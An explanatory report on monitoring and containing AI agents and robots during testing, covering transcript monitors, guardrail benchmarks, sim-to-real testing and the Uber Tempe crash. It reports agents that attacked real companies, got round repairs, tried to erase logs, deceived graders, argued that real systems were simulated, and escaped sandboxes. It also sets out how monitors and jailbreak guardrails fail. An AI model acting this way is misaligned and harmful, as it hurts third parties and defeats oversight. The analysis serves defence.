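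False alarms add up in the same way. One of the runs in which Claude attacked a real company contained 2,074 actions. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 actions and ends the run at the first flag would stop about 19% of harmless runs of that length. Testers can tolerate that if a lost run wastes only computing time, but they will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

Anthropic uses a modified version of the classifier during training. Penalising a model each time the classifier catches it could teach the model to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour, and the modification is meant to remove that incentive. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or a newer version of the classifier was ready.

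Cybersecurity tests involve breaking into computers, so a monitor also needs instructions on what the test permits. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to give their monitor the scope of the exercise and to have it check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person.

### Replaying the incidents

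Anthropic later ran the records of its first three incidents through several monitors to see which would have caught them. The new blocking monitors caught them reliably. But Anthropic had built those monitors in response to these incidents, so the result is weak evidence about how they would handle a different kind of failure.

The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would also have blocked all three. They were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would have blocked any legitimate cybersecurity test as well.

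Two other monitors are better evidence of how well general-purpose monitoring works. The first is auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which checks each proposed action unless a rule already allows it. If it refuses an action, it tells the agent why and lets the agent try something else. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user. The second, an offline monitor, reads transcripts after the agent has acted.

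| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Actions that the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Enough to flag the incident, but only after the model described the harm |

In limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The research model's figure may be low because auto mode's instructions allowed the normal activities of a hacking exercise, and this attack looked much like such an exercise.

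The 1% for Mythos 5 has a more worrying cause. The offline monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before it acts. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written there that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

However, the monitor caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, so removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake. It would be sensible to check each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raises a flag. This costs more and produces more false alarms, but it prevents a single misleading explanation from clearing a whole run.

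OpenAI also monitors chains of thought. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July, but focused it on staff use of coding agents rather than on research tests. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

These monitors depend on models to keep writing down what they are doing. The models in OpenAI's incident were explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the programs that graded them. Some tried to erase or alter their message logs, but no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the copies its monitors read. Training can make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic found that it had accidentally scored models on their chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because models might learn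 to hide their real reasoning.

### Searching stored transcripts

Transcripts are most useful when testers know what they are looking for. In July, Anthropic made its first search, using an AI agent to review roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed the January incident, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

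Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, in two stages. A simple scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases is a fair test of the method, but four is a small number, and the first stage would miss any harm that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

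### How long it took to notice

| | Activity outside the test | When the organisation noticed | Delay | What drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | A security tool detected unusual activity by internal accounts |
| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Data was leaving through a network that hides its users' locations |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | January | August | About 7 months | Staff were collecting transcripts for an outside review |

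The eleven-day figure understates OpenAI's delay, because its agents had also reached the internet on 26 May. Measured from then, the delay was nearly eight weeks. OpenAI says an internal team noticed at around that time that agents were exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scan to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the shared package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call responders advised that the test could continue. Network scanning is normal in such a test, which may be why the alert seemed less serious than it was. A second alert, on 5 July, led to repairs, but agents bypassed them three days later.

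The intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for six days when OpenAI noticed the July activity. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert of 19 July concerned agents inside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's staff did not connect the two cases until 20 July.

AISI's testing team was reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI had ended every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged the unusual route the data took. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

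AISI's weakness was detection, whereas OpenAI received a timely alert on 27 June but made the wrong decision. OpenAI's new rules address how staff decide what to do about alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

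Under this rule, a test is paused when there is doubt, instead of continuing as it did in June. An hour would also have been fast enough to matter, because the agents inside Hugging Face needed almost 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrative control across several clusters.

OpenAI is adding tripwires too. A typical tripwire is a decoy, such as a password that no legitimate task needs. Any use of it is suspicious whatever reason the agent gives, so no one has to interpret the agent's intentions to raise the alarm. The tripwire works only if the agent finds the decoy and is fooled into using it.

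### A switch that someone has to hold

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* warns that a programmer who activates the wrong function while standing within a robot's reach can get hurt. The teach pendant therefore has a three-position enabling switch, which makes the robot's movement depend on the person's attention.

The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, as *Robot stopping functions* explains. Both are necessary because some people drop what they are holding when startled and others clench their fist, according to the switch manufacturer IDEC. A switch with only "pressed" and "released" positions would keep the robot moving if the technician clenched their fist.

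The electrical standard for machines, as *Operation of enabling switches* describes it, adds that the robot must stay stopped when the switch returns from the fully squeezed position to the middle. Otherwise a person who clenched in fright and then relaxed slightly would restart the robot. The switch also has two contacts, so that a controller can compare them and detect a fault in either.

ABB's *JSHD4*, the product page for one such switch, lists troubleshooting, programming and test running among its uses. The switch would suit a first trial of a language model on a real robot arm. But a bored technician can hold it while looking at a phone instead of the arm, and nobody can hold it through a run of many hours.

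Supervision within sight is a looser arrangement, in which a person stands where they can see the robot and the space around it, with a stop button in reach. The supervisor can see things that the robot's own cameras may miss, such as a visitor coming through a door behind it, and there is no delay from a video link. But the supervisor still has to notice and react. Berman and colleagues, for example, did not stop their robot dog until it had dragged the bin a couple of metres.

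### The safety driver in Tempe

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when the system fails. On 18 March 2018, this arrangement failed during an Uber test in Tempe, Arizona, and the car killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

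The car was a Volvo on which Uber had installed its own experimental driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on its second lap of a fixed test route, and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). It was night, but the street was lit. A woman was walking her bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
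| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, but classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and that its normal braking could not prevent it |
| About 1 second | The driver looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles (63 km) per hour. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. In that situation the system relied on the driver, who by then had about a second to react.

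The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. A rough calculation supports this. The car was about 100 metres away when its sensors first detected the pedestrian. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second each second, can stop from 45 miles per hour in about 60 metres.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and ruled out tiredness, intoxication and inexperience. It described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a system that usually works. The board criticised Uber for failing to recognise or control this risk.

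Uber had also removed other protections that might have made up for an inattentive driver. It had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off while Uber's system was driving. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings to see whether its drivers were watching the road.

The tests of software agents in 2026 had much the same weaknesses. The testers had switched off the automatic safeguards that protect ordinary users, and nobody read the records of the tests in time. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, made Volvo's safety systems available during tests, and began to monitor drivers' attention live. AISI and Anthropic made roughly the same change to their monitoring of agents eight years later.

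A robot stops when the technician lets go of the enabling switch, but Uber's car kept going when its safety driver did nothing. Engineers can't give the driver such a switch because cutting the power to a car in traffic isn't safe. They can instead have the car slow down and pull over when a camera detects that the driver has looked away for too long, provided the driving system can do so safely.

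### Approval fatigue

Users supervise coding agents in a way that is closer to the enabling switch, because the agent asks for permission before it runs a command and doesn't run it unless the user approves. Unlike the driver in Tempe, the user gets a clear prompt and has as long as they need to answer.

People who answer one permission request after another can stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code approve about 93% of permission requests. That figure is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have been harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to change the habit.

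A better measurement would mix in some requests that any attentive person should refuse, and count how many people approve them. Airport X-ray machines test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. For coding agents, the harness could generate the false requests and ensure that approving one has no effect. Users would find this annoying, so it is more practical for professional testers than for customers.

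Trained reviewers also let problems continue after a warning. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The decision at OpenAI on 27 June was similar. The monitor worked, but the people who investigated its alert let the test continue.

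Sending the user fewer requests should help. Auto mode uses a classifier for most decisions and asks the user after several refusals in a row, when there is already good reason to look closely. The user depends on the classifier for everything else. The classifier blocked the research model only 7% of the time, so the user might have seen no request at all.

### Guardrails for robots

Researchers have built similar automated reviewers for robots, usually called guardrails. These are separate programs or models that check a robot's instructions, plans or actions and block those they classify as unsafe. Until October 2026, guardrails were hard to compare because each team had tested its own in its own way. Then Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six of them to the same simulated household robot.

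A guardrail can act at three stages. At the perception stage, it checks the instruction, and sometimes the camera image, before the robot plans. At the planning stage, it checks the complete plan. At the control stage, it checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

The researchers used 300 unsafe instructions, covering hazards such as fire and poisoning, and 300 ordinary household tasks. They disguised the unsafe instructions with five kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to bypass a model's safety training). The results below are for a robot whose planner was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. All the guardrails in the table take only text as input.

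| Guardrail and stage | Unsafe tasks it never interrupted | Unsafe tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks it interrupted | Time it added per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | All | 47.7% | None | None |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, perception | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under 1 second |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, planning | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard, planning | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | Under 1 second |
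| AgentSpec, control | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | Practically none |
| RoboSafe, control | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 seconds |

Every guardrail reduced harm, but none was best on all measures. AgentSpec checks each action against fixed rules, so it is very fast and rarely interferes with safe tasks, but it missed four out of five unsafe tasks. MADRA, in which several language models debate the instruction before the robot starts planning, missed 22.1% of unsafe tasks and let 13.4% end in harm. The debate took almost 10 seconds.

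RoboGuard, which checks plans against formal rules, did not interrupt 82.1% of the unsafe tasks, yet only 23.9% ended in harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning, where the guardrail reports what is wrong with a plan and has the robot make a new one. A test that counted only uninterrupted tasks would have ranked RoboGuard last, even though it prevented about half of the harm.

When the Llama Guard guardrail received the camera image as well as the text at the planning stage, the share of unsafe tasks it never interrupted rose from 44.4% to 66.1%. The image mostly shows an ordinary kitchen, which may have made the requests look harmless. It also halved the number of safe tasks that Llama Guard interrupted, so part of the effect was to make the guardrail more permissive overall. Claude's offline monitor also became worse at detection when it had more information, because much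 of that information suggested that nothing was wrong.

The stage at which a guardrail operates affects how far a robot gets before the guardrail stops it. Llama Guard stopped unsafe tasks at the perception stage after 2 to 6% of the time the robot would have needed without a guardrail. At the planning stage it took 30 to 88%, since the robot had to finish its plan first. Control-stage guardrails have the most exact information about the next action, but by then the robot has already carried out some of the earlier ones. It may be holding a knife or have turned on a stove, so stopping is not necessarily safe.

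When the researchers averaged five measures of safety, usefulness and speed, the text-only Llama Guard at the perception stage ranked first and RoboSafe last. The order was the same with a second planner, DeepSeek-V3.2. But the average weights all five measures equally, which few laboratories would agree with. The top-ranked Llama Guard setup still let a fifth of the unsafe tasks end in harm, far too many to rely on it near people. The jailbreaks targeted the robot's planner, and an attack designed to get past the guardrail itself would probably succeed more often.

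### How RoboSafe works

RoboSafe has a language model write safety conditions that a program can check. If the robot is about to switch on a microwave, the model might write the condition "no metal object is inside the microwave". The program then looks up what is inside. If it finds a fork, RoboSafe blocks the action and can propose a correction, such as taking the fork out first. RoboSafe repeats this process before every action, which causes a long delay.

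The approach has an advantage against jailbreaks because innocent wording doesn't remove a physical hazard, such as a fork in the microwave when the robot reaches for the switch. RoboSafe missed between 3.7 and 16.8% of the unsafe tasks, depending on the kind of jailbreak, and had the best results against most kinds.

RoboSafe interrupted about 93% of the unsafe tasks and 91% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Interrupting 92% of all tasks at random would have produced about the same rates. With RoboSafe attached, the robot completed 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conditions that are far too sensitive, so better-written conditions might keep much of the protection while allowing the robot to work.

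Monitoring would also be harder in a real kitchen. The simulator supplies the exact position and state of every object, so RoboSafe can look up where the fork is. A physical robot has only its sensors, and a condition about what is inside the microwave is of little use if the camera cannot see through the door.

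## Simulation and the move to real hardware

The guardrail tests took place in a simulated kitchen, where a missed hazard harmed nobody. Simulation is the least expensive form of containment, but its results may not hold for a real robot arm, so engineers introduce real hardware one piece at a time. Testers of software agents have almost the opposite problem, because their sandboxes can be so realistic that models connected to the real internet have described it as a simulation while attacking real companies.

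### From simulator to supervised trial

A robot usually goes through five stages of testing. The conditions in the last column are examples that a laboratory would adapt to its own robot and hazards.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Bad plans and collisions, over thousands of varied runs | Real friction, sensor faults and delays | The robot stays within its limits, even with simulated faults |
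| Real controller, simulated physics | Late commands, overloaded processors, wiring faults | How the real arm bends, slips and grips | Commands arrive on time under full load, and every stop signal works |
| Tethered robot | Real motors, balance and sensor noise | Free movement over long distances | Measured stopping distances are short enough, and the robot moves as the simulator predicted |
| Restricted area without people | Whole tasks and long runs | How the robot and people react to each other | Many full tasks without leaving the area or needing an emergency stop |
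| Supervised trial | Real users, clutter and interruptions | Rare failures, and what happens with nobody watching | Supervisors seldom have to step in, and engineers understand each case |

Singh and colleagues describe a similar sequence, from tests on fixed datasets to monitoring after release. They warn that later stages are not better in every way. A supervised trial involves real people, for example, but testers cannot use it to repeat a near-collision a thousand times.

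Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a robot arm's real controller to a computer that simulates the arm's physics. The controller sends motor commands to the computer, which calculates how the arm would respond and sends back the matching sensor signals. Engineers can cut a cable or freeze a sensor reading to see what the controller does, without the risk of a moving arm hitting someone.

This kind of test can reveal delays that do not appear in a pure simulation. Suppose a controller normally corrects the arm's path every 10 milliseconds, but takes 100 milliseconds when its processor overheats. An arm moving at 1 metre per second then travels 10 cm between corrections instead of 1 cm. A simulator that waits for each command, as Berman and colleagues' simulator did for legged robots, would not show the difference.

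Containment has to increase as the test adds real components. Singh and colleagues want network isolation as soon as the simulation includes the robot's production software, and emergency stops and interlocks once it includes real hardware. A robot that gets a new language model or gripper should go back to the simulator, at least for a shorter set of tests.

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, while a team with one tethered robot might manage 30 in a day. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, so they can't show that failures are rare, but the team can use them to check whether the simulator predicted the robot's behaviour correctly. If it did, the simulated trials become much better evidence of how often the robot fails.

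### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on real hardware. Much of it comes from the sensors. Cameras blur when the robot moves, laser scanners get weak reflections from dark or shiny surfaces, and motion sensors drift. Singh and colleagues point out that adding random noise to perfect sensor readings does not reproduce these faults. A scanner may miss a black table leg every time, whereas random noise would average out over several readings.

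Contact is also hard to simulate, because a small error in the friction of a cup can decide whether it slips out of the gripper. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, engineers can vary the friction, lighting and sensor noise from run to run, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions. This supports claims only about conditions within that range. They can also measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match, which helps under the conditions they measured. More realistic images help the robot's vision but don't make the simulated contact more accurate. Singh and colleagues conclude that none of these methods removes the gap, so testers should report how much of it remains.

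### Testing robots in generated video

A conventional simulator needs a physical model of every object, and soft objects and people are especially hard to model. Google DeepMind has tried using its video generator, Veo, instead. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots.

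The researchers first trained Veo further on recordings of robots so that it would respond to movement commands. A test starts with pictures of a scene from four cameras. A pretrained policy uses these pictures to choose the robot arms' next movements, and Veo generates video of what those movements would do. The policy then uses the new pictures to choose the next movements. After eight seconds of this, a person watches the video and judges whether the robot completed the task.

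On familiar tasks, the generated trials ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, Veo predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most, and the real trials showed the same pattern. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

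A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the real success rates were 80, 60 and 40% and the predictions were 40, 30 and 20%, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Choromanski and colleagues therefore also report a ranking error, which they calculate in two steps. For each condition i, they find the largest real difference from any condition j that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it:

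V_i = max |R_i − R_j|, over every j that the simulator puts in the wrong order with i

Here R is the real success rate. The ranking error is the average of V_i over all conditions. Suppose the real rates are 80, 70 and 40%, and the simulator swaps the first two. Then the values of V_i are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and the error is about 0.07. For the changed scenes, the error was 0.06, so Veo misranked only conditions with fairly similar real success rates. Both results are imprecise because they come from only a handful of conditions.

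Video of this quality is useful for choosing between policies and for finding situations that cause them to make mistakes. In one video, a policy instructed to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush reached for a banana instead. But a laboratory can't use such video to determine how often a robot will fail. Even predicted success rates that are too low aren't necessarily a safe kind of error, because some of the errors come from faults in the video, such as an object appearing from nowhere, and similar faults could hide a dangerous contact.

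The researchers also used Veo to look for unsafe behaviour that would be too risky to provoke with real people and objects. They edited hazards into pictures of a table and wrote an instruction for each scene. They left out openly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could refuse those without a simulation. The scenes they kept were somewhat ambiguous. They might include several bottles, one of which was unsafe to handle, a spot too near the edge to put something down safely, a knife that the robot had to grip by the handle, or a person within reach.

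When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a human hand near the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors still inside. The researchers repeated both scenes with props on a real robot, which behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that generated video can reveal real problems. But the study reports examples instead of a rate, so it does not establish how many problems the video misses.

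The video also has limits that matter for safety. It often shows contact with small objects incorrectly, and many hazards take longer than eight seconds to develop. It also doesn't measure force, so it can show a gripper touching a hand but not whether the gripper is pressing with 50 newtons or 200.

### What a test result can support

Singh and colleagues offer a way to work out how much we can conclude from a test like this. They first state what property the system had, in which sandbox, under which assumptions, over which scenarios, and with how much uncertainty. That result may then support a claim about real use, but it does not prove the claim.

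They rate the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions, including how realistic the test is, whether others can repeat it, and how well its results carry over to real use. Each rating is Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. The testers then choose the dimensions that the claim can't do without. The overall support is the lowest rating among those:

E(D) = min e(d), over every dimension d that claim D needs

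One of the case studies concerns the claim that driving software with a high success rate in CARLA, a driving simulator, is ready for city streets.

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the test | Strong | Testers can script the traffic and the weather |
| Reproducibility | Moderate | Testers can replay runs, but the software and its assets change over time |
| Realism | Moderate | The simulated sensors and traffic are only partly realistic |
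| Timing | Weak | The simulation does not run in real time |
| Transfer to real roads | Weak | Nobody has compared the results with real driving |

Support for the claim is Weak because the claim depends on realism, timing and transfer. The developers would learn more from driving a few of the same scenarios on a test track than from running another million in CARLA. More simulation would not change the rating, because it would not improve the timing or the comparison with real roads.

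Greater realism does not always help either. In another case study, researchers tested an attack-detection program on a working water treatment plant built for experiments. The evidence was Strong on six dimensions, but it came from one plant and one set of attacks, so it gave Weak support for the claim that the program would protect a different plant.

The result of the rule depends heavily on which dimensions the testers consider necessary. Singh and colleagues rate the CARLA evidence as Strong for a narrower claim, that new driving software has not become worse in the simulated scenarios. But comparing two versions surely requires repeatable runs, and reproducibility was only Moderate. Counting reproducibility as necessary would lower the overall rating to Moderate. Singh and colleagues propose taking the list of necessary dimensions from a safety standard where one exists. They accept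 that the choice is more open to dispute where there is no standard, as with software agents.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for weak evidence of another. That seems right for a decision about letting a robot near people. The same rule applies between stages, so even a huge number of simulated runs gives only weak support for a field trial if nobody has checked the simulator against the hardware. Under this rule, the Veo tests would support a fairly confident claim about which policy is better at these tasks, but no claim that the robot presses gently enough on a hand, because the evidence on force is rated Absent.

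### Software agents that call the real world a simulation

The simulation-to-reality gap is much smaller for software agents than for robots. A tester can give a coding agent the same operating system, tools and files that it would have at work. The test mainly lacks other people and permanent consequences. Singh and colleagues present another case study in which agents complete office tasks using imitation websites and tools. They rate the support for letting such agents use someone's real accounts as Absent, however many tasks the agents complete, because nothing in the test has real consequences.

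A language model may also reason about whether its surroundings are real, and this reasoning can be wrong. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the prompts described a fictional exercise, wrongly told Claude it had no internet access, and did not specify which systems were in scope.

Anthropic initially said, in July 2026, that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had accepted Claude's stated reasoning too readily, and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

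The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Several times, when it saw signs that the internet was real, it wrote that its next step would work whether or not it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from midway points in the run, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly acted as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

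The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

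### AISI's replay

In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic. In the worst of these runs, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run for AISI to find out what would have stopped it.

In long runs, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the project's maintainer. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued from this edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers also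 asked the model separately whether the attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The instruction worked far better than the added evidence, but a 12% failure rate is still much too high to rely on. Testers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might work better than in a summary that partly contradicted it.

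Mythos 5 gave many poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the attack, which they see as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task. They say they would need information about the model's training to be confident of the cause.

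Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and the newer Claude models suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested. A model that attacks in a simulation might therefore not attack real systems, and one that behaves well might do so because it has recognised the test.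 This makes better scores from newer models hard to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring bad behaviour whenever a model's output describes its situation as a simulation, because such output also appears when the situation is real. They cite an OpenAI finding that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of cases in the company's internal use, where the work was real. AISI (2026) concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

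### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

Several of these incidents began with a task that the agent had no legitimate way to finish. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that its misconfigured tasks had no apparent solution, which "pushed" models towards less acceptable routes. Mythos 5 also reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that the only remaining route went through the maintainer, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this reasoning circular because it assumes that the route was intended.

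Anthropic warns outside testers that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish the task, which makes them more likely to go beyond the scope of the test. But it began testing its own models on an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real only after the incidents. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly describing the environment as simulated.

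Impossible tasks may also do harm during training. Anthropic says that training tasks which a model can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than the original model or Anthropic's released models. The experiment used tasks that reward cheating, so it does not isolate the effect of impossible ones, and Anthropic does not consider cheating the only cause of the incidents. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for various faults, including being broken.

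### Applying the lessons to robots

Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction remains valid when the facts change. If a claim turns out to be false, the model may start to treat everything else it encounters as possibly fake.

In a robot cell, too, an instruction works better than a factual claim. The claim "There is nobody in the cell" becomes false when a technician walks in, and a model given that claim might then classify the technician on camera as one of the laboratory's test dummies. The instruction "Do not move the arm while anything that looks like a person is in the cell" applies to people and dummies alike. The prompt still needs some factual claims, such as the weight of a tool, and testers have to check those before each run. Instructions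 in the prompt affect only the language model. A pretrained policy that receives the command "forward, half a metre per second" will carry it out regardless of the prompt, which is one more reason to have a separate safety controller.

Testers should also check that the task can be done. For software, they can run a known solution. For a robot, an engineer can steer the same arm through the task by remote control, which would show whether a lid is too tight for the gripper or a shelf is out of reach. The result doesn't stay valid as long as it does in software, because the battery runs down and objects roll away. Robots therefore need an acceptable way to give up, such as putting down what they are holding and reporting the problem. Software agents need one too. In the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its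 task.

Testers may still want to set an impossible task to see whether the agent gives up or does something dangerous. For a robot, the simulator is the best place to start. The arm might push harder on the lid, fetch a knife to pry it open, or pick up the wrong object, as the policy in the Veo tests did with the banana.

The most important rule is that safety must never depend on the agent correctly distinguishing real tests from simulated ones. In robot testing, a single setting often determines whether the harness sends commands to a simulator or to a real arm, and an engineer may choose the wrong setting. The model would then move a real arm after being told that it was in a simulation. A physical switch that cuts power to the motors during simulated runs would prevent this mistake from injuring anyone. In real trials, the safety controller should enforce the same limits on speed and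 force regardless of how the model classifies its surroundings.

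## Robots as networked computers: where both kinds of containment are needed

A safety controller is the last of several computers between a language model and a robot's joints. Someone could alter a command at any of the earlier ones, and the connection between any two can fail. Most of these computers are also on a network, so a software agent may reach a machine that nobody meant to connect, and an intruder may use a robot to reach other computers.

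### From the data centre to the joint

Suppose an agent has to lift a beaker with a robot arm. The model runs in a data centre, perhaps in another country, and issues a call such as "raise the gripper 20 cm at 0.2 metres per second". The harness, on a computer in the laboratory, checks the call and sends it over the local network to the robot's computer. That computer works out how far each joint must turn and sends the motor controllers a stream of small targets, often hundreds a second. Each motor controller adjusts the current until its joint reaches the target. The safety controller measures the movement independently and can cut the power.

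| Link | Containment that applies | Who could alter the command | If this link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the data centre | Limits on the account that the model uses | Whoever trains or hosts the model, or plants text where it will read it | The arm finishes its last command and waits |
| Harness | Permission scoping and runtime monitors | Anyone who controls that computer, including an agent with a command line | Checks stop, but programs already on the robot keep running |
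| Local network | Firewall, encryption, a separate network for the robot | An intruder on the same network | The arm stops only if it has a time limit of its own |
| Robot's computer | Logins, security updates, software limits | Anyone who exploits a flaw in it | The motor controllers receive no targets and should brake |
| Motor and safety controllers | Rated limits on speed, force and position | Anyone who can change the safety settings or the wiring | Power off, brakes on |

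A check cannot catch changes made to a command after it has passed. If the harness approves a speed of 0.2 metres per second and an intruder on the local network then changes it to 2, only the robot's own limits can prevent the faster movement. This is a realistic worry, because researchers found that one humanoid sent unencrypted messages between its sensors and actuators and did not properly verify which outside services it was communicating with, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*.

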